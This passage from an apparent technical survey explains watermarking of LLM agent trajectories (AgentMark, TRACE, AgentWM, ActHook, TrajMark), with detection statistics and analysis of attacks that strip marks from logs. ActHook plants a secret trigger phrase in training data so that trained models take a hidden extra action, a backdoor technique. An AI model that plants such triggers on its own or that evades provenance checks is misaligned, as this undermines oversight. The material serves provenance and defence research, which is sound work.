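Single tasks are usually short, so verifiers often add up the evidence from several trajectories before testing for a watermark. Gao and colleagues measured the benefit for red-green watermarking with GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how often the verifier detected the watermark at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Trajectories pooled | ToolBench | ALFWorld, standard tasks | ALFWorld, less familiar tasks |
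|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 56.2% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A single ToolBench task is almost useless for detecting the watermark, since the verifier would flag 1% of unmarked tasks anyway. Even the best of the other watermarks in the comparison had a detection rate of only 13% on one task. Gao and colleagues built the larger pools by resampling a limited set of trajectories, so a rate of 100% means that the verifier detected the watermark in every resampled pool.

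*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* found similar results in a separate test of a SeqWM-style watermark on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With intact logs and a 1% false positive rate, the verifier detected every ToolBench group of 20 trajectories. On ALFWorld, groups of three were enough for 99–100% detection. The bias was much stronger than the one An and colleagues used, with a target of choosing a keyed action 95% of the time.

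One ALFWorld log is often enough to detect AgentAnchor's watermark. At a threshold of 0.001, Rahaman and colleagues detected it in 47 of 50 single logs and in all ten pools of five logs. But these logs were unusually long, with 2,375 decisions in total, or 47.5 per task, close to the limit of 50. About three-quarters of those decisions carried the watermark. An agent that finished in 20 steps would leave less than half as much evidence.

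On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the same system detected the watermark in 17 of 30 single logs and in all six pools of five logs. Only 59% of the steps carried the watermark, partly because the agent wrote its search queries without the key. The pooled results are encouraging but few. Ten detections in ten attempts are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%, and six in six with a rate as low as 61%.

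Recovering an identifier takes more evidence than confirming a watermark. AgentAnchor's identifier has eight bits, enough to distinguish 256 owners. The verifier recovered the correct identifier from 42 of 50 single ALFWorld logs and 13 of 30 single WebShop logs. It succeeded on every pool of five logs.

Pooling works only if the verifier has good reason to think the logs share a source, such as a single customer account. If only half of the decisions in a pool come from the marked agent, the average excess of hits is halved, and the verifier needs four times as many decisions in total, or 1,600 instead of 400 in the example with a 60% hit rate. The verifier also has to choose the logs before scoring them, because selecting the highest-scoring logs from a large collection would bias the result toward the real key and make the p-value invalid.

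## Hiding a mark without changing the action probabilities

A distribution-preserving watermark does not change the agent's action probabilities. Like Claude's text watermark, it replaces the random number that selects each action with one computed from a secret key. The computed number is indistinguishable from a random one to anyone who lacks the key. The verifier uses the key to recompute the number and check whether it leads to the action in the log.

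For example, suppose an agent is 70% likely to search and 30% likely to book. The software can choose by taking a number between 0 and 1 and searching if it is below 0.7. In a marked log, the recomputed number always gives the recorded action. For an unmarked agent with the same preferences, it would give the recorded action 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). The probability of thirteen matches in a row would then be less than one in a thousand.

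The number has to change from one decision to the next, so the software computes a new step key each time by hashing the secret key with some context. The verifier must also be able to find this context in the log. Huang and colleagues suggest using the step number, the latest observation and the recent history. In their social media simulations, they used the agent's last three behaviours.

### How AgentMark picks an action

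AgentMark appeared in January 2026, and Huang and colleagues published it that July at ACL, a major language-processing conference. It hides an identifier in the agent's decisions. As in *Agent Guide*, the software first prompts the model to output a probability for every available action.

The identifier's bits cannot directly choose between actions with unequal probabilities. A random bit is a fair coin, so it can only replace a choice between equally likely options. AgentMark gets around this by splitting the agent's probabilities into several groups, called bins, within which every action is equally likely. The method has four steps:

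1. Sort the actions from most to least likely, so that p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ.
2. For each k, create a bin containing the k most likely actions. Its weight is k·(pₖ − pₖ₊₁), where pₙ₊₁ is zero.
3. Pick one bin with a keyed number, so that each bin's chance of being picked equals its weight.
4. Pick an action within the bin, using the next bits of the message and a second keyed number.

If the probabilities are drawn as a row of bars, from tallest to shortest, horizontal cuts at the top of each bar divide the row into slices. Each slice has the same height across all the bars it includes, and its area is the weight of the corresponding bin.

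The proof that the probabilities are preserved is short. The i-th most likely action belongs to bins i, i + 1 and so on up to n. If the software picks bin k, it takes each of the k actions in it with probability 1/k. The total probability of action i is therefore the sum, from k = i to n, of

k·(pₖ − pₖ₊₁) · (1/k) = pₖ − pₖ₊₁.

In this sum, every term except pᵢ cancels, so the agent takes the action with exactly its stated probability.

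### Encoding and decoding one decision

The ticket-booking example, with its probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, produces five bins.

| Bin | Actions in the bin | Height of the slice | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | Search, book | 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Search, book, pay | 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | Search, book, pay, check in | 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04 | 0.16 |
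| 5 | All five | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Checking in, for example, is in bins 4 and 5. Its probability is 0.16/4 + 0.40/5 = 0.12, as it should be.

Suppose the first keyed number is 0.62. The first four bins cover the range from 0 to 0.60, so the software picks bin 5. The next two bits of the message are 01. The software masks them with two keyed bits, 11. It flips each message bit where the keyed bit is 1, which gives 10. Masking makes the bits look random even if the message has a pattern.

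The bin has five positions, numbered 0 to 4, with the codes 00, 01, 10, 110 and 111. The masked bits are 10, the code for position 2. The second keyed number is 0.27, which the software multiplies by 5 and rounds down to get a shift of 1. This moves the choice to position 3, and the agent checks in.

The cyclic shift is needed because the five codes are not equally likely. If the bits are random, each two-bit code comes up a quarter of the time and each three-bit code an eighth. The shift moves the result by a random number of positions, wrapping around at the end, so every action has a one-in-five chance.

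To decode the decision, the verifier recomputes the keyed numbers from the secret key and the logged context, and again gets bin 5 and a shift of 1. Checking in is at position 3, so the original position was 2 and the masked bits were 10. Removing the mask gives the message bits, 01.

This only works if the verifier has the agent's stated probabilities, since they determine the bins. Both sides also have to round the probabilities the same way and break ties in the same order.

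A bin of five actions carries two bits three-quarters of the time and three bits otherwise, for an average of 2.25. The limit for five equally likely options is 2.32 bits. The AgentMark paper's formula gives 2.4 bits, which exceeds the limit because the formula treats the five codes as equally likely. Averaged over all the bins, the ticket decision carries about 1.56 bits, or 74% of its entropy. Most of the remaining entropy is used to pick the bin. Bin 1, for example, is picked 15% of the time and carries no bits because it contains only one action.

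### Turning the bits into an identifier

For each bit it embeds in the log, AgentMark uses the step key to select a random set of the identifier's bits and embeds their parity, instead of embedding the bits in order. The parity is 0 if the set contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. If the identifier is 1011 and the key selects the first, second and fourth bits, the embedded bit is 0 because two of those bits are ones.

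The verifier knows which bits the key selected, so every embedded bit gives one linear equation. In this example, the equation is x₁ + x₂ + x₄ = 0 modulo 2. Recovering an L-bit identifier takes L independent equations. These can come from any decisions, which helps when steps are missing from the log.

Random equations sometimes repeat information from earlier ones, so the verifier usually needs a few more than L. With k extra equations, the chance of a unique solution is at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is about 99.6% for k = 8.

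Surplus equations also reduce false positives. An unmarked log still produces equations, but their right-hand sides are random. Independent equations have a solution whatever their right-hand sides are, so they cannot show that a log is marked. Once they have fixed the identifier, an unmarked log satisfies each further equation only half the time, so each surplus equation roughly halves the false positive rate.

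Huang and colleagues tested this for a 128-bit identifier, running 1,000 simulated trials per setting and accepting a log whenever its equations had a solution. The last column of the table gives the expected rate for completely random equations.

| Surplus equations | Unmarked log accepted | Log accepted with a wrong key | Expected for random equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | 60.6% | 61.0% |
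| 2 | 22.7% | 23.3% | 22.1% |
| 4 | 7.0% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 14 | 0% | 0% | 0.006% |

With no surplus, the rate is 61% rather than 100% because 128 random equations often include redundant ones, which already act as a check.

The simulation confirmed the algebra but did not test unmarked agents. It built equations from action numbers in 281 ToolBench trajectories and used random bits in place of the answers from an unmarked log. In a real log, the same context and action can recur, giving the verifier the same equation and answer again. The copy always agrees with the original, so it provides no evidence of a watermark. If half of ten surplus equations were copies, the false positive rate would be about 3% instead of 0.1%.

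### How many tasks an identifier needs

AgentMark embedded an average of 25.5 bits per task on the standard ALFWorld test set and 4.93 on ToolBench with DeepSeek-Chat. Gao and colleagues later measured it with GPT-5.4-mini and got 53.9 bits on ALFWorld and 1.68 on ToolBench. The table shows how many tasks the verifier would have to combine at these averages if they all carry the same identifier.

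| Benchmark and model | Bits per task | 128-bit identifier | 128-bit, with 8 surplus | 8-bit identifier | 8-bit, with 8 surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-Chat | 25.5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 53.9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ToolBench, DeepSeek-Chat | 4.93 | 26 | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| ToolBench, GPT-5.4-mini | 1.68 | 77 | 81 | 5 | 10 |

The 8-bit identifier, with its 256 possible values, is far more practical for short tasks. The number of bits carried also varied by task in the DeepSeek-Chat runs. The easiest type of ALFWorld task carried 14.0 bits on average, while tasks that involved placing two objects carried 37.1.

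The figure of 4.93 bits may be slightly too high. It is the average of 0.49 bits per decision times ten, the maximum number of decisions per task, but solved tasks took only 7.2 decisions on average. Even if every failed task ran to the limit, the average would be about 4.1 bits. The figure for GPT-5.4-mini is much lower, probably because it made few decisions per task.

### The exponential race

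TRACE, released in July 2026, uses a different sampler, which comes from text watermarking. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, credit it to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. TRACE has two separate watermarks, and only one, called the selection channel, affects which actions the agent takes.

The software computes a separate keyed number r, between 0 and 1, for every available action. It then gives each action a finishing time,

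−ln(r) / P,

where P is the action's stated probability, and the agent takes the action with the shortest time. The table shows an invented example with three actions.

| Action | Probability P | Keyed number r | −ln(r) | Finishing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.83 |
| Book | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| Pay | 0.2 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 5.25 |

The software chooses booking here, although searching is more likely overall. Likely actions have an advantage because the software divides by a larger number for them, but it can still choose an unlikely action if that action's keyed number is close to 1.

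The race preserves the probabilities because of a property of exponential random variables. If r is uniform between 0 and 1, −ln(r) has an exponential distribution with rate 1, and dividing it by an action's probability P changes the rate to P. The chance that the action is still running at time s is then e^(−P·s). To win at time s, the action must finish then while all the others are still running. Since the actions' probabilities add up to 1, the density of this event is P·e^(−s). Integrating this density over all times gives P.

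To test a log, the verifier recomputes r for the action the agent took and gives the decision a score of

−ln(1 − r).

In the example, r is 0.75 and the score is 1.39. The winner of a race tends to have a high r, so marked decisions tend to score high. In an unmarked log, r has no connection to the agent's choice and the average score is 1. For n decisions with a total score of X, the z-score is (X − n)/√n. If the keyed numbers are independent, the total for an unmarked log follows a gamma distribution, so the verifier can also compute an exact p-value.

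This test needs the action, the actions available at that step, and the context used to derive the step key. In TRACE, that context is whatever actions the log records for the preceding step. Unlike AgentMark's decoder, the test does not use the agent's stated probabilities.

The test shows only whether the mark is present. To add an identifier, a provider can use a different key for each customer and test the log with every key, as Fernandez and colleagues describe for text. Each extra key raises the chance of a false positive, so keeping the overall rate at 1% with 256 customers requires a threshold of about 0.004% for each key.

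### Why predictable decisions carry little signal

A watermark that preserves the probabilities can only use randomness that the agent already has.

Gao and colleagues proved a lower limit on the signal for the exponential race. If H is the entropy of the decision in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats), the average score of a marked decision is at least

1 + H/2.

An unmarked decision averages 1, so the watermark adds at least half the entropy. It adds exactly half only when the choice is forced, in which case the entropy is zero and the watermark adds nothing.

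The proof starts from the average score when an action of probability P wins. If 1/P is a whole number, this average is the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + P, and a smooth extension of the sum covers other values. For example, an action with a probability of 1/4 scores 2.08 on average when it wins. Gao and colleagues showed that this average is always at least 1 + ½·ln(1/P). The average of ln(1/P) over the agent's choices is the entropy, so averaging the bound proves the theorem.

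Earlier work on text had a stronger bound than the one Gao and colleagues thought was new. Fernandez and colleagues proved a bound with a factor of π²/6 − 1, or about 0.645, instead of one half, but they used an entropy-like sum over the words the model chose. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) proves the same bound for ordinary entropy.

The table compares the two samplers for a choice between two actions. The extra score is how much a marked decision's score exceeds 1, the average for unmarked decisions.

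| Agent's preference | Entropy (bits) | AgentMark: average bits embedded | Race: guaranteed extra score | Race: actual extra score | Race: decisions for an expected z-score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 64 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 80 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 246 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | about 6,900 |
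| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | impossible |

AgentMark's capacity falls faster than the entropy of the action distribution. When two actions have probabilities of 90% and 10%, AgentMark picks a bin with a single action 80% of the time and can't embed anything. It can embed one bit each time it picks the other bin, which happens 20% of the time.

Preserving the probabilities makes the watermark harder to detect in these two-way choices. When the two actions have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the red-green rule with its usual bias needs only about 85 decisions to reach an expected z-score of 4, because it also pushes the agent towards actions it would otherwise rarely take.

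The race does better when the agent has more options. With four equally likely actions, its expected z-score is 1.08·√n, compared with 0.76·√n for red-green watermarking. A count of hits with an expected rate of one half cannot give a z-score above √n, even if every decision is a hit. The race may have done so well on ALFWorld because agents there often have many plausible moves. Gao and colleagues measured z-scores of about 94 and 103 for the race on the two test sets, compared with 37 and 34 for red-green watermarking. On ToolBench, where tasks are short, the race's z-score averaged only 4.5 over six groups of tasks.

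Huang and colleagues compared AgentMark's capacity with the entropy of the stated probabilities for 18 types of task and two models. The average capacity stayed below the average entropy in all 36 cases, as it must. With DeepSeek-Chat, AgentMark embedded between 57% and 77% of the available entropy, which fits the 74% calculated for the ticket example. The ranges for that model were:

| Benchmark | Average entropy (bits) | Average capacity (bits) |
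|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard tasks | 2.25–2.67 | 1.36–1.88 |
| ALFWorld, less familiar tasks | 2.39–2.93 | 1.64–2.24 |
| ToolBench | 1.38–1.97 | 0.79–1.47 |

Eight of the 36 average capacities are below one bit, so the averages must include some decisions with no embedded bits, although the paper says such decisions were excluded. The averages may therefore overstate the agents' freedom by less than the paper's description implies.

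### What "unchanged" means

The guarantee covers the probabilities the agent states when asked, which may differ from the ones it would otherwise act on. Huang and colleagues therefore define preservation relative to the stated probabilities. *MemMark* (2026), which uses a similar sampler to watermark what an agent writes to its long-term memory, also preserves the model's self-reported weights. AgentAnchor calculates its probabilities from the model's own token probabilities, but Rahaman and colleagues do not claim that the results match the model's true choice probabilities.

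Elicited distributions also vary when the same agent repeats a task. Huang and colleagues measured this variation with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For the first decision, where every run starts from the same situation, the divergence was 0.07 on ToolBench and 0.08 on ALFWorld. Over all decisions it rose to 0.18 and 0.46, because the runs had reached different situations. Comparing success rates with and without elicitation separately tests whether asking for probabilities harms the agent's performance.

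If the model's answer is unreadable, TRACE treats all the available actions as equally likely, and the sampler preserves those equal probabilities instead of the agent's own. An agent that would have searched 90% of the time might then search only half the time. The watermark would also become easier to detect, because equal probabilities give the highest entropy.

A second condition is that the probabilities are averages over possible keys. Once the key, the context and the stated probabilities are fixed, the race has only one possible winner. The same is true of AgentMark once the identifier is also fixed. If the agent is 70% likely to search and 30% likely to book, 70% of keys make it search and 30% make it book. Biased watermarks generally don't preserve the probabilities even on average. Under the red-green rule, an agent with a 90% preference for one action would take it only about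 77% of the time, averaged over keys.

The guarantee for a single decision also does not automatically extend to a whole trajectory. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, distinguish three levels for text, which carry over to agents:

- A step-wise distortion-free watermark preserves the probabilities of each choice taken alone.
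- A weakly distortion-free watermark preserves the probability of a complete text, or of a complete trajectory.
- A strongly distortion-free watermark preserves the joint probabilities of many texts or trajectories produced with the same secret key.

A sampler that preserves single choices also meets the other two standards if no step key repeats. Wu and colleagues call a repeat a key collision.

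### When the same context and key recur

Suppose an agent searches with probability 70% and books with probability 30%, and it meets the same situation twice with the same step key. Without a watermark, it would search once and book once in 42% of cases. With the watermark, it always makes the same choice both times, although each choice is still 70/30 when averaged over keys.

The effect is larger over many tasks. If an unmarked agent divided its orders evenly among three equally good suppliers, a marked agent that saw the same context each time would send every order to one of them. Retrying is also less useful. Wu and colleagues point out that a user who asks a watermarked chatbot to regenerate an answer may get the same text again. For an agent, restarting a failed task could lead to the same first mistake.

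When two decisions share a key, no sampler can match an unmarked agent and still leave a detectable signal. Let P(k) be the probability of an action when the step key is k. Averaged over keys, the probability that both decisions lead to that action is the average of P(k)². To match an unmarked agent, this must equal the square of the average of P(k). The two are equal only if P(k) is the same for every key, but then the key doesn't affect the agent and there is nothing to detect. Wu and colleagues prove the general result and propose a sampler that reduces the distortion but weakens the watermark.

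How often keys recur depends on the context used to derive them. AgentMark's general design can include the step number, the observation and the history, so keys should not repeat within one trajectory, though two tasks that begin identically will share their first key. The version for the simulated social network uses only the last three behaviours. The Twitter-like platform has six possible behaviours, so only 216 full histories are possible. TRACE's context covers only one previous step, so repeats are also likely there. A longer context would make repeats less frequent, but someone editing the log would have more places to disrupt the key.

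Recurring keys can also make the test unreliable. In text, Fernandez and colleagues found an unmarked passage to which the red-green test gave a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because the same few tokens kept recurring. Counting each combination of context and token only once brought the measured false positive rates into line with theory, except when the context was empty. They checked this on 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten keys.

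Gao and colleagues use the same remedy, but their results suggest that some dependence remained. When they tested marked ALFWorld logs with a wrong key, the average z-scores for the race were −4.5 on the standard tasks and −2.4 on the less familiar ones. A score of −4.5 or lower should occur by chance only about three times in a million. They treat the negative values as harmless, since a low score cannot cause a false positive. But scores this far from zero mean that the assumed distribution does not fit these logs, and a different wrong key might produce scores that are too high.

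Within a single trajectory, the software can keep a list of used contexts and draw a truly random number whenever one repeats. This removes the collision but leaves that decision unwatermarked. Giving every trajectory its own secret key would prevent collisions between tasks, but Wu and colleagues consider this impractical because the verifier would have to try every key, and each attempt adds to the risk of a false positive.

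Rahaman and colleagues instead keep one secret key and add a fresh session number to the context. The log records this number, so the verifier knows which step keys to compute. Their watermark is biased, but adding a session number would also prevent collisions between trajectories in AgentMark or TRACE, as long as every session number is new and stays in the log.

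## Using equivalent tool calls and added actions as the mark

Even a watermark that preserves an agent's action probabilities determines which action the agent takes on a given occasion. A designer can instead leave important decisions alone and mark only choices that should not affect the outcome, such as which of two email services delivers a message. The designer can also add harmless actions, such as rereading a file the agent has just edited.

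These marks can reveal that someone trained a model on an agent's logs or edited a log. They are safe to use only if the substituted or added actions are harmless.

### Replacing tool calls with equivalents

AgentWM, which Wang and colleagues released in February 2026, uses sets of interchangeable action segments. A segment is one tool call or a short sequence of calls. The table shows the five kinds of equivalence and how many sets the researchers found for each.

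| Kind of equivalence | Example | Sets |
|---|---|---|
| Different vendors | Sending an email through Outlook or through Gmail | 38 |
| Different levels of detail in the input | An email tool with separate fields, or one that takes an instruction such as "Write to Bob" | 13 |
| Different names for one interface | Version 1 or version 2; the European or the American address | 22 |
| An optional extra step | Booking a flight, with or without a call that retrieves the confirmation | 15 |
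| One call or several | Moving a file, or copying it and deleting the original | 13 |

An embedding model, which represents descriptions as vectors so that software can compare their meanings, searched a library of 3,673 tools and discarded pairs with little in common. From the rest, a language model proposed about 207 candidate sets of equivalent tools. A separate language model then checked whether the tools in each set do the same thing, and a sandbox ran them on test cases to compare their outputs and side effects. This left 101 sets. Two of the researchers inspected a random 50 of them and found no inconsistencies, which makes it unlikely that more than four of the 101 are faulty.

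However, a language model simulated the tools in the sandbox by writing their outputs. Two email services can behave identically in such a simulation even if the real ones differ in price, speed or the permissions they require.

For each set, AgentWM favours one segment. If the agent naturally uses that segment with probability p, the watermark changes the probability to

p·e^δ / (p·e^δ + 1 − p),

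where δ is the strength of the bias. At a strength of 2, a natural rate of 50% becomes 88%, and a rate of 20% becomes 65%. This is the same calculation as in red-green watermarking, but the favoured segment stays the same from one step to the next. Each customer's logs carry the bias in a different random selection of 5 to 20 sets. In the largest of the three domains tested, which has 39 sets, this allows about 343 billion combinations.

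AgentWM makes the replacements after the agent has acted, just before the platform returns the log to the customer. The agent's final answer stays the same. For example, an agent might send a message through Outlook while the customer's log names Gmail. The substitute call never runs, so it can't affect the task, but the log no longer accurately records what the agent did. That is a problem if the platform uses the log for billing. A provider that wanted both a watermark and an accurate log would have to run the substitutes, and any difference between the tools would then affect the customer.

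### What a copied model inherits

To test a suspect model, the owner gives it a private set of tasks and records how often it uses each segment. The software compares these frequencies with the watermark's target frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the set counts as a match if the divergence is below a threshold. For example, if the target is 88% and the suspect uses the favoured segment 80% of the time, the divergence is about 0.009 bits, which is a match under a threshold of 0.01. Wang and colleagues recommend declaring a model a copy if at least three sets match.

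In each of three domains (social, business and data), the researchers trained 12 copies on marked logs and 12 control models on clean data. With well-chosen thresholds, the test separated copies from controls almost perfectly in every domain. But the researchers chose the thresholds using the same models, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. There were also few controls, and even zero false alarms among all 36 would be consistent with a true false positive rate of up to 8%.

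The pattern of matching sets can also identify the account that collected the training data. The table shows how often the software picked the right account as the number of innocent customers grew.

| Domain | No innocent customers | 5,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Business | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Social | 92% | 86% | 81% |

The software always names the account with the most similar pattern, so most errors in a large pool would point to an innocent customer.

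These results are for Qwen3-4B. With 50,000 innocent customers, tracing accuracy was 93% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Ministral-8B, another small open model. Wang and colleagues also trained copies that used a different base model from the original agent, but they report only how well those copies performed tasks, not whether the watermark survived.

The watermark survives training because a student model learns the frequencies in its training data. If the logs show Gmail 88% of the time, the student will use Gmail about that often. A distribution-preserving watermark leaves the overall frequencies unchanged, so the student has no bias to learn. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) shows this difference in models that control robots. After a student learned from a marked teacher, detection of a distribution-preserving watermark fell to chance, with an AUC of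 about 0.50. (The AUC is the probability that a marked example scores higher than an unmarked one.) A watermark that added the same bias whenever the robot was in the same state remained detectable, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.87.

The same should apply to AgentMark and TRACE if their step keys rarely repeat. If the keys repeat, a student model could learn the resulting patterns. *TextSeal* (2026) found that all three text watermarks it tested can pass from teacher to student, and repetition may also explain why.

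A student model also learns patterns of behavior unrelated to a watermark. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examined a coding model trained on the logs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that it had inherited its teacher's full vocabulary of actions. A test for copying must therefore look specifically for the secret frequencies. AgentWM's controls are useful here because they were trained on the unwatermarked version of the same data and still did not look like copies.

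The controls are less informative about agents from unrelated developers. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that language models favour some functionally equivalent tools over others, and that most models prefer the same ones. If AgentWM happens to favour a popular tool, an unrelated agent may already use it about as often as the watermark's target. Some controls matched a set by coincidence, and a threshold of one or two matches produced false alarms. It is unknown how often an unrelated agent would reach three matches.

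Someone who plans to copy an agent can try to remove the watermark from the logs before training. Wang and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the five kinds of equivalence but not of the sets active in the logs. The attacker found only 23% of the marked elements, and about three-quarters of the elements it flagged were unmarked. Its edits also lowered the logs' quality score from 0.877 to 0.514. A more direct attack would be to build a separate list of interchangeable tools and choose among them at random. This would erase the bias in every set the list covered, but Wang and colleagues do not report testing it.

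### Added actions that respond to a secret phrase

A company that publishes a dataset of agent trajectories cannot give every user a different version. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (Meng, Gong and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents ActHook, a watermark for this situation. Any model trained on the data learns to take an extra action when a request contains a secret phrase.

To prepare the dataset, the software selects 5% of the trajectories and adds the phrase to the user's request in each. For maths and web search tasks, the phrase was "It is an interesting question." A helper model then writes an extra step, called a hook action, in the style of the existing log, without removing any of the original actions. The researchers ran the hook actions for bug-fixing tasks to get real results, but the helper model made up the results for maths and search tasks.

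The owner can later give a suspect model the same tasks with and without the phrase, and compare how often the hook appears. The owner also tries a sham phrase, "OK!", to check that the model does not react the same way to any added words.

Hook actions can be standalone (they fit anywhere in a trajectory) or contextual (they follow a particular event). The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The last two columns come from a single-task test run eight times per condition.

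| Dataset | Hook action | Type | Increase in hook rate with the phrase (percentage points) | Detection rate at 1% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (maths problems) | Print the versions of software libraries | Standalone | 79 | 97.4% | 0.995 |
| MATH | Check that the problem makes sense | Contextual | 54 | 73.0% | 0.963 |
| SimpleQA (web search) | Visit google.com to test the connection | Standalone | 77 | 95.0% | 0.996 |
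| SimpleQA | Open the first search result | Contextual | 52 | 39.4% | 0.879 |
| SWE-Smith (bug fixing) | Inspect the workspace | Standalone | 41 | 41.2% | 0.883 |
| SWE-Smith | List a file after creating it | Contextual | 71 | 62.4% | 0.942 |

The average AUC is 0.943, but detection rates at 1% false positives vary widely. Those rates are more relevant to an accusation of theft. Opening the first search result is probably a weak signal because agents often do it anyway.

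As with biased watermarks, more test runs make detection more reliable. Suppose a marked model uses the hook in 60% of runs with the phrase, and the owner already knows that the rate without it is 10%. By the paper's formula, about ten runs are enough to catch 95% of marked models at a false positive rate of 1%.

Contextual hooks were more detectable than the other kind only on SWE-Smith. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the longer trajectories, where such hooks blend in more naturally. The wording of this hook may also have helped, because the researchers told the helper model to give the secret phrase as the reason for checking the file, which directly links the phrase to the check in the training text.

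The results also depend on the model. On SWE-Smith, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model barely learned the hooks, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59. A 14-billion-parameter version reached an AUC of nearly 1 for the standalone hook and about 0.87 for the contextual one. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) tested similar hooks on two small Qwen3 models. It detected the standalone hooks 93.6–100% of the time, with false alarms in at most 1.9% of tests.

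This kind of inheritance also occurs outside tool use. In *Asking Back* (2026), a hidden instruction gave a chatbot's replies a recognisable habit, and models trained on those replies learned the same habit.

Removing a hook through further training takes a lot of data. Meng and colleagues continued to train a marked search agent on clean trajectories, and detection fell only slightly until the clean data reached about 60% of the original dataset's size. Rewriting the dataset with a language model before training was more effective against the contextual hook, whose AUC on SWE-Smith fell from 0.94 to 0.56. The AUC for the standalone hooks stayed at 0.945 or higher on all three datasets.

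The hooks had little effect on task success. Across three sizes of Qwen model and three datasets, models trained on data with contextual hooks had an average success rate 0.5 percentage points higher than those trained on clean data. With standalone hooks, the average was 1.2 points lower. The success rate fell in seven of the nine standalone comparisons, so standalone hooks may slightly reduce success, although the drop could also be due to chance.

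### An identifier in the way an agent reads files

*TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) applies the idea of equivalent actions to coding agents, which usually read many files before changing any. Unlike AgentWM, it replaces actions before they run, so the log matches what the agent did.

TrajMark recognises three kinds of read-only action and gives each one two forms: exploring a directory's structure or its metadata, searching by content or by name, and reading all or part of a file. In one published log, the agent proposed `open reproduce.py`, but the software instead ran `cat "$(pwd)/reproduce.py" | head -n 40`, which prints the first 40 lines of the same file.

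The choice of form carries information about a six-bit identifier, which can distinguish 64 deployments. The software considers only the first suitable read of each filename in a run and uses the key to select about 30% of filenames. For each selected filename, it uses the key to pick some of the identifier's bits and computes their parity, as in AgentMark.

Suppose the identifier is 111111 and the key picks the first, third and fourth bits for `reproduce.py`. All three are ones, so their parity is 1. The software then flips the parity once for each of two keyed bits that is 1. If the keyed bits are 1 and 0, the parity flips to 0, which stands for a partial read. A verifier with the key sees the partial read, reverses the flip and gets the equation x₁ + x₃ + x₄ = 1 modulo 2. The equation depends on the filename, not the position in the log, so inserting an unrelated action does not change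 it.

The verifier combines the equations from a batch of runs and scores all 64 possible identifiers. It returns an identifier only if the equations determine a single best one with a z-score of at least 3.09, which takes ten or more marked filenames. In an unmarked batch with ten filenames, a particular identifier would pass by chance about 1 time in 1,000. But the chance that at least one of the 64 would pass is about 6%, so the verifier has to choose the identifier to test for before looking at the results.

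The keyed flips also protect against false positives from ordinary habits. An agent that always reads whole files satisfies only about half of the equations on average, because the key decides separately for each filename what a whole read means. AgentWM has no comparable protection.

Zeng and colleagues tested three coding agents (SWE-agent, OpenHands and OpenDev) with three language models, in 27 batches of 50 tasks. The verifier recovered the correct identifier from every batch, though all of them carried the same one, 111111. It still recovered the identifier from 96.3–100% of batches after random insertions, deletions or replacements affecting 20% of the actions. But when an attacker who knew exactly which reads carried the watermark deleted 30% of them, the verifier recovered the identifier from only 10 of 27 batches.

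### Seals that reveal edits

TrajMark also adds read-only actions, called seals, to help a verifier find later changes to the log. The software places them after important steps such as edits and test runs. The key and the preceding segment of the log determine which of 12 forms each seal takes. In one log, the agent edited a source file, and the software then added a command that printed the file's first 40 lines.

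If someone later changes a protected action, the seal required for that segment usually no longer matches the one in the log. The two still match by chance one time in 12, so an additional seal covers every pair of segments to give the verifier a second check. The chance that both checks miss a simple change to one segment is about 1 in 144. A final seal covers the end of the log.

The verifier detected 95.5–100% of single changes in the nine combinations of agent and model, but could only locate them roughly. For random single changes, it gave a region containing the change 95.8% of the time. The median region was 15 actions long, more than a third of the average run of 41 actions. The seals also don't protect some information, including the output of commands and the filenames in exploratory reads, so someone could change these without triggering an alarm.

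The identifier adds no actions, but the seals added an average of 7 to each SWE-agent run, an increase of 22%. A run with four protected segments, for example, needs four segment seals, two seals for the pairs and one final seal.

### When equivalent actions have different effects

TrajMark's experiments show that replacing too many reads can seriously harm an agent's performance. They compared the system with a version that chose between the two forms at every eligible read, instead of only at the selected ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, overall and for SWE-agent with two of the language models.

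| Version | All 1,350 runs | SWE-agent, DeepSeek V4 Flash | SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 26.3% | 36.7% | 28.0% |
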